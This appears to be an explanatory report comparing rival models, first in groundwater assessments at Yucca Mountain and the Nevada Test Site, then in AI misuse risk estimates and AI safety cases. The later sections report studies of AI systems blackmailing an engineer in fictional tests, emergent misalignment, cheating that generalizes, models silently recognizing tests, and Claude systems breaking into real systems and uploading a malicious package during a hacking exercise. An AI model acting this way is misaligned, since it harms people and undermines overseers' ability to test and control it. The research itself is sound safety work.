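N is the number of measurements and S is the sum of the squared misfits, each weighted by the accuracy of the measurement. The penalty rises with the number of calibrated parameters, because a flexible model can fit almost any data. The Akaike criterion adds 2 for each parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion adds ln N. Neuman chose the Kashyap criterion, which also accounts for how precisely the data determine the parameters.

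Neuman and Peter Wierenga wrote NRC's *A Comprehensive Strategy of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis* (NUREG/CR-6805, 2003) to help its staff review waste sites, and their strategy includes joint prediction with several models. They advised modellers to keep adding alternatives until they could find no other plausible explanation, and then to test the alternatives in stages, first as ideas against the data, then as simple calculations and finally as full models. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues reviewed 59 studies in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* (2019) and reported that few modellers follow this advice.

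### Two models and twenty measurements

The earlier example with models A and B shows how the updating works. Model A predicts a mean dose of 1 millirem a year and model B predicts 50, and the assessor gives B a prior weight of 0.1. Suppose the assessor now calibrates both to 20 water levels, and the sum of squared misfits is 24 for A and 20 for B. A's typical error is only about 10 percent larger than B's. If both models have the same number of parameters, the penalties cancel, and the data favour B by a factor of

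(24 ÷ 20)¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

where the exponent is half the number of measurements. The posterior weight on B is

0.1 × 6.2 ÷ (0.1 × 6.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.41

and the mean dose rises from 5.9 millirem to

0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 50 ≈ 21

so a slightly better fit to water levels takes the site over the 15 millirem limit.

With 100 measurements and the same ratio of misfits, the factor would be 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000, and B would get 99.9 percent of the weight. Adding measurements can therefore shift nearly all the weight to a single model. The formula treats the measurements as independent evidence, but neighbouring wells often share the same error. A model that is slightly wrong about one part of an aquifer may then fit worse than its rival at every well there.

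The result also depends on the penalty. Suppose B needed two more parameters than A to achieve its fit to the 20 water levels:

| How the assessor calculates the weights | Weight on B | Mean dose (millirem a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weights only | 0.10 | 5.9 |
| Fit alone, with no penalty | 0.41 | 21 |
| Akaike criterion | 0.09 | 5.2 |
| Bayesian information criterion | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| GLUE, with E = 1 | 0.12 | 6.8 |

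The last row uses generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), in which the likelihood can be set to S⁻ᴱ, with E chosen by the analyst. Setting E to 0 ignores the data, and a very large E gives all the weight to the best-fitting model. In this example, an E of 10 reproduces the second row. GLUE can keep the weight from collapsing onto one model, but only because the analyst decides how much the data should count.

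An assessor also can't tell from the weights whether all the models fit poorly, because the weights depend only on the ratio of the misfits. If both sums of squares were ten times larger, B's weight in the first calculation would still be 0.41. The assessor therefore has to check separately whether any model fits well enough to be given a weight.

### Twenty-five models at the Nevada Test Site

The most thorough application near Yucca Mountain concerns three underground nuclear tests conducted in granite at the Nevada Test Site in the 1960s. The Department of Energy wanted to know how much radioactivity groundwater might carry south from there into the Yucca Flat basin. *A Model-Averaging Method for Assessing Groundwater Conceptual Model Uncertainty* (Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2010) combined five interpretations of the geology with five estimates of recharge, the water that reaches the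 aquifer from the surface.

One panel of experts weighted the geological interpretations and another weighted the recharge estimates. Neither panel clearly favoured one option. The combination with the highest weight received 8.4 percent, about twice the 4 percent that each of the 25 models would get under equal weights. The team then calibrated every model within a regional model that had nearly 5,000 observations of water levels, changes in level and flows. It compared the models using the 59 observations of levels and level changes in northern Yucca Flat.

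Each of the four criteria gave practically all the weight to two of the 25 models, but not always the same two. One model received 92 percent under the Bayesian information criterion and 0.2 percent under Kashyap's. Three of the criteria put all the weight on a geological interpretation in which a fault rearranges the rock layers. The experts had considered this interpretation less plausible than the standard one.

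Ye and colleagues judged that using only two models would defeat the purpose of the study, because the 25 models predicted very different flows. They switched to GLUE, which gave each model a weight between about 1 and 14 percent. They acknowledge that this does not make GLUE theoretically better. Choosing the method partly for the weights it produced is uncomfortable, but they had a sound reason to distrust the other weights. They had calibrated the models to the whole region but calculated the criteria from one corner of it, so the theory behind the penalties may not have applied.

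With the GLUE weights, differences between the models contributed much more to the variance of predicted water levels than parameter uncertainty within each model. The averaged prediction therefore had a wider range than the single models' predictions, and its range was widest in different places from theirs. Geology mattered more than recharge. *Use of Numerical Groundwater Modeling to Evaluate Uncertainty in Conceptual Models*, a shorter account of the project, attributes the method to Neuman and also reports that model choice was the main source of uncertainty. The comparison between model and parameter uncertainty is not quite even, because the team varied only rock permeability within each model, not the other uncertain parameters.

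Combining components under equal weights also favors techniques that have more versions. Two of the five recharge estimates are versions of one infiltration model, and another two are versions of a method that uses chloride in the water. Each of these techniques therefore gets 40 percent of the weight, while a simple formula based on rainfall and elevation, which has only one version, gets 20 percent.

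In *Incorporation of conceptual and parametric uncertainty into radionuclide flux estimates*, Reeves and colleagues extended the 25 models to simulate the movement of radioactivity. They generated 200 random networks of fractures in the granite for each model, for a total of 5,000 runs. Fracture density most strongly influenced how much radioactivity got out, though they had tuned it to match the flow in each regional model. Applying the weights lowered both the average release and its variance, so weighting rival models does not necessarily widen the range of results.

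Parameters mattered more than structure at Frenchman Flat, another part of the test site, where ten underground tests took place. Ruskauff and Crowe (2010), in *Model Uncertainty Approaches*, used a base model of the geology and several alternatives to estimate the volume of water that might become too contaminated to drink within 1,000 years. Different ways of assigning rock properties within one geological model affected the results more than changing the geology did. They suggest that this may be peculiar to the site, which has complicated geology but only 26 observation wells and one pumping test. Calibration also provided no information about one of the alternative geologies, which could in principle have had a larger effect.

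### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true flow under Nevada, so these studies cannot show whether averaging improves predictions. Rojas, Feyen and Dassargues (2008), in *Conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater modeling*, used an invented aquifer instead. It was five kilometres long and had a river, five pumping wells, and two water-bearing layers separated by a less permeable one. They tried to reproduce the water levels from 16 wells in this "true" system using seven models, each with one to three layers.

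Rojas and colleagues rejected two of the one-layer models because their predicted water levels were always wrong by more than five metres in at least one well. The other five models received weights between 0.18 and 0.22, so the water levels hardly distinguished a one-layer aquifer from the true three-layer one. Their flow predictions still differed a good deal. The choice of model contributed 5 percent of the variance in the predicted flow out through the western boundary and about 30 percent of the variance in the predicted flow into the river.

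For all five flows they examined, the true value lay within the middle half of the averaged distribution, whereas some of the simpler models missed it. The middle half of a perfectly calibrated distribution should contain the true value only about half the time, so the averaged range may have been a little too wide, although five related flows are weak evidence of this.

The test also gave the method two advantages that a real assessor lacks. The set included a model with the same three layers as the true aquifer, and the modellers gave each layer its correct average permeability. If the three-layer model had been missing, the weights of the remaining models would still have added up to 1.

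Rojas, Feyen and colleagues (2010) added other kinds of data in a later experiment with a similar aquifer, described in *On the value of conditioning data to reduce conceptual model uncertainty*. Measurements of groundwater flow and river discharge separated the models much better than water levels had, and sharply reduced the variance of the predictions. Rojas and colleagues also report that the averaged results in their earlier work were very sensitive to the prior weights, so when the data are weak, the results of Bayesian averaging depend largely on prior opinions about the models.

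Present data cannot update the weights on future events. Meyer, Nicholson and colleagues (2008), in *Incorporating Scenario Uncertainty within a Hydrogeologic Uncertainty Assessment Methodology*, extended Neuman's method to scenarios and applied it to uranium in the groundwater at Hanford. They considered two ways the neighbouring Columbia River might behave in future. The weights on these river scenarios remained a matter of judgement, although measurements could change the weights on the models.

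### Many models or one

Many hydrologists prefer to build a single consensus model and improve it as data arrive. Enemark and colleagues explain that these modellers handle uncertainty about the model's structure mainly by adding detail, which turns it into uncertainty about parameters, or by making cautious assumptions. The Yucca Mountain project took the first approach with its models of flow direction and the second with stress corrosion cracking.

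A team that maintains a single detailed model can examine it closely, and calibrating one model takes far less work than calibrating 25. A detailed model can also represent intermediate cases that a list of extremes leaves out. But a model with too many adjustable processes becomes too slow to run thousands of times, and a team that has spent years on one structure is reluctant to replace it.

Enemark and colleagues favour using several models and illustrate the risk of relying on one with the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland. When the developer applied for approval, the geological data were consistent with at least two explanations of where some culturally important springs get their water. The impact assessment used one that predicted an acceptably small effect on the springs, and the mine went ahead.

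Their review also shows how far multi-model practice falls short of the theory. Only 30 of the 59 studies tested their models at all. In many, the alternatives were simpler and more complicated versions of the same idea, or different teams' best guesses, which can be nearly identical. Modellers often use the same data to calibrate the models and then to weight them, which favours a wrong model whose calibrated parameters compensate for its errors. All the studies that assigned prior weights made them add up to 1, leaving no weight for models that nobody had thought of.

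Averaging can also produce an answer that no model supports, like the 21 millirem in the example. Enemark and colleagues recommend reporting percentiles instead, although the Yucca Mountain rule would still require a mean.

Newer techniques address some of these problems. Hierarchical averaging, which Tsai and Elshall introduced in 2013, arranges the modelling choices in a tree and calculates how much each contributes to the total uncertainty, much as the volcano study did. Another family of methods samples models and parameter values together, switching between model structures during the run. Geophysicists already use these methods, and Enemark and colleagues suggest that hydrologists should too. Neither technique can add a missing model. In *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research*, Batelaan, Enemark and colleagues (2022) found that groundwater modellers rarely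 test several hypotheses, and they accept that a complete set is not fully achievable.

Rival models may be most useful for deciding what to measure next. Enemark and colleagues describe a study in which four models of an aquifer all matched the water levels, but measurements of dissolved helium then ruled out three of them. At Yucca Flat, all 25 models fitted most of the water levels about equally well, and five observations accounted for most of the difference in fit. Ye and colleagues therefore advised against collecting more data in the trough where water levels are lowest, and recommended the area upstream of it, where the models differ.

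## Rival models of misuse in AI safety cases

Developers of advanced AI systems have also begun to write safety cases, for which they must estimate how much harm people might deliberately do with a system. This requires a misuse model, an account of who would misuse the system, what steps they would take, and which of those steps the AI makes easier. The misuse model plays the same part in this estimate as a conceptual model does in a repository's performance assessment.

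Most companies test what a system can do and add safeguards once its abilities pass a threshold, rather than estimating the risk of misuse directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case based on such tests. In an inability case, the developer argues that the system is not capable enough to help an attacker much. In a mitigation-based case, the developer accepts that it is capable enough and argues that safeguards keep the risk low. Both require the developer to assume something about how a capability leads to harm.

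### What the European code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced models who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. The estimate may be qualitative or quantitative.

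Signatories must also carry out risk modelling, which the Code defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" to harm, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Their methods must be "state of the art", which the Code does not define. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that there is no consensus on what this means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have little guidance on how to present uncertainty or the variety of possible pathways.

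The Yucca Mountain rule has a separate clause on alternative conceptual models, but the Code's modelling requirement has no such clause. A provider could apparently meet the requirement with a single model of each pathway.

### Five steps with the same numbers

An invented example shows how much the structure of a misuse model can matter. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of them necessary, and experts give each step a 0.3 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

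0.3⁵ = 0.00243

or about 0.24 percent. But suppose a single capability decides all five steps, so that an attacker who has it succeeds at every step and an attacker who lacks it fails at every step. The chance is then 30 percent, more than 120 times higher, with identical parameters.

The two models still give very different results when their parameters are sampled. If each step's probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the independent model gives 0.03 to 1 percent, and the single-capability model gives 20 to 40 percent.

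It can help to ask the experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. An expert who believes that a single capability determines success at every step will then answer 0.3 for the first step and 1 for the rest, and the product is 30 percent. This works less well between the extremes. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.5, and the other half succeed with probability 0.1. Each step still has a 0.3 chance overall, and the true chance of completing all five is 1.6 percent. Conditioning only on the previous step gives 1.1 percent, which is too low because success at four steps is better evidence of skill than success at one.

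It also matters whether the deciding capability varies between attackers or is a fact about the AI system. For 100 attempts in a year:

| Structure | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps | 0.24% | 0.24 | 22% |
| A capability that 30% of attackers have | 30% | 30 | practically 100% |
| A capability that the AI gives to every attacker or to none | 30% | 30 | 30% |

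In the terms used for repositories, uncertainty about the capability comes from chance in the middle row and from ignorance in the last. The expected number of successes is the same in both, but the last row is the only one where a test of the AI system could settle whether there will be any.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independent parameters, an assumption they say is rarely justified. Modelers make it partly because accounting for correlations takes more work. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45.

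### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed published misuse models come from the research group SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

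expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the models, an attack fails if any required step fails, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. The analysts took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives.

To estimate the effect of AI, the analysts tied each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They asked experts what value the factor would take if a given task were the hardest one an AI system could solve. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part, and the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. This scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, a low and a high value, and the expert's confidence in that range. The experts then discussed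 and revised their answers.

For the other eight scenarios, the analysts used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. When the analysts tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

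The analysts used Monte Carlo sampling. For each run, they picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. This pick resembles a selection parameter, but it selects among experts' estimates rather than model structures. The sampling covers only lack of knowledge about the parameters, so the results show how uncertain the expected damage is, not how much damage might vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues list the two-loop method as a possible extension.

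The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues present the figures as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on them.

The nine scenarios describe different attacks, and the analysts did not run rival model structures for any of them. They considered mapping every route through one typical computer network, but decided that no single network could represent all the others and that the data were too sparse.

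The model's structure captures part of the dependence between steps, because the experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. But it omits how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although the analysts expected easier attacks to attract more people. If AI doubles the chance of success and the number of attackers doubles in response, the damage rises fourfold rather than twofold.

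They also set the "leak" term, which represents routes to success that nobody modelled, to zero. In the five-step example with independent steps, an unmodelled route with a 1 percent chance of success would raise the total about fivefold, from 0.24 to 1.24 percent. A leak term is one of the few ways to reserve some probability for models nobody has thought of, but its size would have to be a guess.

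### Safeguards that cost attackers time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, chose a quite different structure. Their case concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and it treats the attacker's time as the thing that safeguards affect. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t.

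Threat specialists estimate most of these inputs, partly from tests of what the assistant can do. A red team, a group of people paid to get around the safeguards, then measures how long that takes. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant would have a 10 percent chance of success after 100 days, and evading the safeguards would take another 60 days. The attacker would then need 160 days to reach the same 10 percent chance, and many attackers would give up before that. The added risk from the assistant is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

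Clymer and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling to simulate a deployment in which attackers start at random times and someone then discovers a way around all the safeguards. With their example inputs, three months passed before the risk crossed the developer's limit, and the developer had promised to respond within one month.

This simulation samples chance events while the inputs stay fixed, the reverse of SaferAI's method. The repository assessors sampled both.

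According to the safety case, some of the six assumptions behind its risk formula are false, though analysts could make all of them conservative. Two of the six are that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts is fixed. In a rival model, the assistant also leads some people to make attempts they would never have made alone. If it doubles each attacker's chance of success and triples the number of attempts, the risk is six times as high, but an analyst who keeps the number of attempts fixed will calculate only a doubling.

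Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model and one of many possible ways to represent the problem, but they did not calculate the risk with any of the others.

### Confidence in the argument itself

A safety case also contains claims that no such formula covers, such as the claim that the company will shut a system down when it should. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in a whole argument. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety engineering, to a published template for an inability case. The template's main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

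In this method, the developer first builds an argument in which every step follows logically and each basic claim has strong enough evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference between them. Finally, people assess any minor doubts that remain and decide whether to accept them.

Barrett and colleagues tried the calculation on a small part of the case. It argues that the developer would notice a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this:

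- monitoring detects the attack within one day
- staff revise the safety case within five days
- the company shuts the system down within one more day

They gave these claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and gave further probabilities to four side-claims, such as that there are no delays between the stages. If all seven are independent, confidence in the conclusion is their product, which came to about 0.2. A more cautious formula adds up the doubts:

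confidence ≥ 1 − (the sum of the doubts about each claim)

This gave zero. For either formula to give 95 percent confidence, each of the seven would need a probability of about 99.3 percent, and a full safety case has many more than seven.

Real use requires a source for the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tested a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by a language model, on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The panel then judged eight doubts about the cyber case and gave seven of them a 62 to 73 percent chance of proving correct. One of the doubts was that companies have little incentive to shut down their own systems.

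Assurance 2.0 deals with doubt about the argument's structure before introducing any probabilities. If a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on that claim. This is stricter than the practice at Yucca Mountain, where analysts could proceed with one model while a rival remained plausible.

But once reviewers accept the structure as sound, the reported confidence leaves out their remaining doubt about it, the problem Ord and colleagues raised about risk estimates. If the argument would justify 95 percent confidence when sound, and the developer is 90 percent sure that it is, it supports only about 86 percent confidence, but the method would still give 95 percent.

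The product formula also has the same independence problem as the five-step example. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so one staff cut could weaken all three. They list independence as an assumption of the cautious formula too, but that formula holds without it, because the combined doubt about several claims can never exceed the sum of the individual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little trust in the absolute values and recommend them mainly for comparing arguments.

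### Knowledge or hands-on skill in biology

Rival models of misuse have been easiest to test experimentally in biology, where people disagree about what stops novices from making dangerous biological agents. Some think novices lack knowledge, which a language model can supply, while others think they lack practical laboratory skill, which is harder to learn from text.

Past events cannot settle this. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains, sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that their base rate is effectively zero, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Two invented models show why this matters. Each gives a novice without AI a 0.2 percent chance of success:

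| | Chance of having the knowledge | Chance of having the skill | Success without AI | Success if AI supplies all the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is scarce | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Skill is scarce | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.2% | 0.25% |

Both models fit the same record, as the soaking and crack models of the hypothetical mountain do. However, AI multiplies the risk by 100 in one model and by 1.25 in the other.

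In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background and 47 with scientific training worked on written and computer-based problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. This shows that language models supply useful knowledge, but it does not show that novices mainly lack knowledge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either language models or the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together represented a longer procedure. About 5 percent of the language model group completed the procedure, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

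Together, the results favour the model in which skill is scarce. The laboratory trial had 153 participants, and only four or five people in each group finished, so it cannot rule out that language models double a novice's chances, but a hundredfold gain over the internet would have been obvious. The trial tested systems from mid-2025. Newer ones may be better at coaching people through practical work, which would make skill less of a barrier.

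### More attackers or stronger ones

In cybersecurity, AI might mainly increase the number of attacks or mainly make each attack more likely to succeed. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs 100,000 dollars. If AI triples either the number of attempts or the success rate, the expected annual damage rises from 5 million dollars to 15 million. But if no current attacker can break a large firm's defences, three times as many of the same attackers would leave it no worse off, while more capable attackers might get in.

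SaferAI's models contain both effects and do not clearly favour either. The number of attacks rose most for phishing and for data theft by low-skilled criminals. With current AI, these data thieves launched more attacks but were no more likely to succeed. In most other scenarios, the success rate rose as well. The analysts found no clear sign that ransomware groups were shifting to larger firms. In the infrastructure models, more attackers chose large facilities, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones.

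This evidence is weak because, for all but one scenario, it consists of a language model's estimates of what benchmark scores imply. Records of real attacks would be better, but Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little and victims often stay silent, so data on failed attempts are especially scarce.

### Models that anyone can download

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained system itself, so anyone can run and modify it. One misuse model centres on the fact that nobody can recall or monitor the copies. Most of the safeguards in Clymer and colleagues' case, including account bans, frequent updates against new evasion methods and the option to restrict access, work only while the developer runs the system, and the promise to respond within a month would not prevent misuse of a downloaded copy.

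The rival model concerns what would have happened without the release. If other developers soon publish equally capable systems, the first release adds risk only until they do. Suppose the published system causes an extra $100 million of damage a year. The release adds $1 billion of damage if nobody else would have released anything similar for ten years, but only $50 million if others would have caught up in six months.

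The two models are consistent on the facts, because copies can be impossible to recall and also make little difference after six months, but they use different baselines. If many developers rely on the second model and each compares its release only with the systems already available, each can truthfully report a small added risk while the total risk keeps rising. An early release may also help others catch up, in which case the delay is partly an effect of the release itself.

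To choose between them, an assessor would need to know how quickly others catch up and how much defenders can do in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues also mention the argument that open-weight models may offset their danger by making society more resilient, but leave it out of their case. Neither their calculation nor SaferAI's compares these accounts.

### Which repository methods carry over

The Yucca Mountain guidelines offered three ways to handle a rival model that matters: adding a selection parameter, running the whole assessment separately for each model, or keeping only the most pessimistic model. Computing time is much less of an obstacle for misuse models than it was for the Yucca Mountain assessment. Clymer and colleagues' model, for example, runs on a web page. The slow part is questioning experts, which can take up to a month of part-time work for a single SaferAI model, and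 a model with a new structure may need new questions.

A selection parameter would work for the two biological models, since both produce the same output. With a weight of 0.1 on scarce knowledge, a novice's chance of success with AI would be

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.25% ≈ 2.2%

About nine tenths of this comes from the model the assessor thinks unlikely, so the result depends almost entirely on a weight that nobody can measure well. Risk dilution could also occur if the assessor began with only the scarce-knowledge model and a figure of 20 percent.

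Running the rival models separately suits this case better. The Yucca Mountain rule required comparing one mean dose with a limit, but the European code lets companies present their estimates in several forms, so a provider could report 20 percent and 0.25 percent side by side and explain what evidence would be needed to choose between them. Neither method is necessary for open-weight releases, because the time others take to catch up can be treated as an ordinary uncertain parameter, as the direction of groundwater flow became at Yucca Mountain.

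The most pessimistic model is sometimes easy to find. In the earlier example, the chance that all five steps succeed cannot exceed that of the least likely step, 30 percent, no matter how the steps depend on each other. A developer who can show that even a 30 percent chance is tolerable does not need to know how the steps are related. The bound fails if a route avoids one of the steps. In cybersecurity there may be no single worst case, because small firms have more to fear from numerous attackers and well-defended firms from stronger attackers. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

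### Attackers who adapt

The most important difference from a repository is that attackers respond to what the developer does. Water may flow through an unmodelled crack, but an attacker who finds one route blocked can deliberately look for another. Suppose an attacker can take either of two routes, with success rates of 5 and 4 percent, and uses the better one. If the developer cuts the first rate to 0.5 percent, a model containing only that route will show a tenfold improvement. But the attacker will switch to the second route, so the real chance of success falls only from 5 to 4 percent.

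The route attackers prefer can change once a developer blocks one, which undermines giving each rival model of misuse a fixed weight. Whether water flows through pores or cracks, by contrast, does not depend on the safety case. An assessor of misuse would have to model the attackers' choice of route and recalculate it for each set of safeguards.

Current models do little of this. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards slow attackers down but do not change their requests or the order they make them in. SaferAI's analysts left out new defences because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. They built their models as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable depends on earlier ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian networks cannot represent feedback loops.

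AI systems also change within months, so a weight based on last year's trial may already be out of date. But evidence arrives much sooner than for a repository. Murray and colleagues hope to register their predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI, then check them against the results. Attack statistics could provide another test, but AI systems and attackers' methods are changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any trend is due to AI.

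## Rival models of generalization in AI safety cases

A misuse model describes what people do with an AI system, but some safety cases depend on what the system does by itself. Barrett and colleagues contrast the inability case with a "trustworthiness" argument, in which the developer accepts that a system could cause harm but argues that people can trust it not to. Evidence for this argument includes tests in which the system had a chance to misbehave and did not.

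The developer then has to infer from behaviour in tests how the system will behave in use. This inference depends on generalization, which is how behaviour learned or tested in some situations carries over to others. Rival models of generalization can fit the same test results, just as the soaking and crack models of the invented mountain both fitted the measured flow.

### When tests predict use

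Suppose a developer sorts the situations a system meets into contexts, such as answering one person's question or writing software in a team of AI agents. The failure rate in use is

r(use) = Σ u(c) × r(c)

where u(c) is the share of use that takes place in context c, and r(c) is the failure rate there. The failure rate in tests is a similar sum, with v(c) for the share of tests in each context:

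r(test) = Σ v(c) × r(c)

The failure rate in tests equals the failure rate in use if the tests cover contexts in the same proportions as use, or if the failure rate is the same in every context. The first condition is hard to meet. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that give a representative picture of a system's behaviour in use. A safety case based on tests therefore relies mostly on the failure rate being about the same in every context.

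Research from 2025 and 2026 supports four models of how the failure rate varies:

- Training gives the system a broad disposition, so the rate is similar everywhere.
- Training changes behaviour only in contexts that resemble the training data.
- Behaviour depends on whether the system treats the situation as a test.
- Behaviour depends on what other AI agents are doing.

More than one of these models can be true of the same system. For example, a broad disposition to follow rules might weaken when other agents break them.

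### Broad dispositions and narrow habits

The best evidence on the first two models comes from an Anthropic experiment reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used tests that place an AI system in a fictional ethical dilemma. In one test, the system reads emails revealing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the engineer. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 system, misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average.

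The researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. In a second approach, they used conversations in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
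| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two systems had nearly the same test score but behaved differently elsewhere. The system trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits, which the training did not target. A developer could not have told from the test scores alone which system had changed more widely.

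Anthropic's released systems show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two systems also differ in other ways.

Several other findings support the narrow model. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failures to safety training that was almost entirely chat and did not carry over to tasks where the system uses software tools. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. Lindsey (2026), at the same company, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character tend to affect only a narrow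 range of situations.

The advice result favours the broad model, since giving advice is unlike acting alone with access to email. Another experiment also favours it. This one used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories resembled the tests. In a smaller Claude system, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

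Bad behaviour can spread just as widely. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a system that learns to cheat on programming tasks can become misaligned in other ways. A developer who finds a fault in one narrow context therefore can't assume that it is limited to that context.

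Neither model fits all training, and small details of the data can determine which fits better. Before training on the advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to agree more closely with the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. A safety case that reports only the subject and amount of training would omit the rewriting, which mattered most.

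The audits in this experiment are still tests. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares most evaluations to showing an image classifier a new fork of a familiar design, which goes beyond the training data, "but not by much". A wooden fork with two prongs would be a harder test, and real use may include many situations that are just as unfamiliar. Anthropic likewise describes evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

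### Systems that recognize a test

A system that behaves better when it recognizes a test will have a lower failure rate in tests than in use. Its answers may not reveal this, because it can recognize a test without saying so.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method for describing a language model's activations, the numbers inside the network, in words. They trained one copy of the model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activations from it. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain about the activations. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognized a test but had not said so. The researchers supported their findings with other methods.

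This shows that models sometimes recognize a test without saying so, but not how much that recognition changes their behaviour. To measure the effect, an experimenter has to change the recognition and keep the task the same. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, which altered the model's activations directly to suppress the internal signs of recognizing a test. If failures rise under steering, recognition may have been preventing some of them. But steering can also disturb other parts of the network, so the experimenter should check that equally large changes unrelated to recognition do not have the same effect.

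A system might instead behave worse when it treats a situation as a test, on the grounds that its actions can't hurt anyone. Tests would then exaggerate the danger. Anthropic at first gave roughly this explanation for a series of real incidents.

### An isolated test that was not isolated

Anthropic gave several Claude systems hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. It told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. They broke into real systems in four incidents, which covered seven runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

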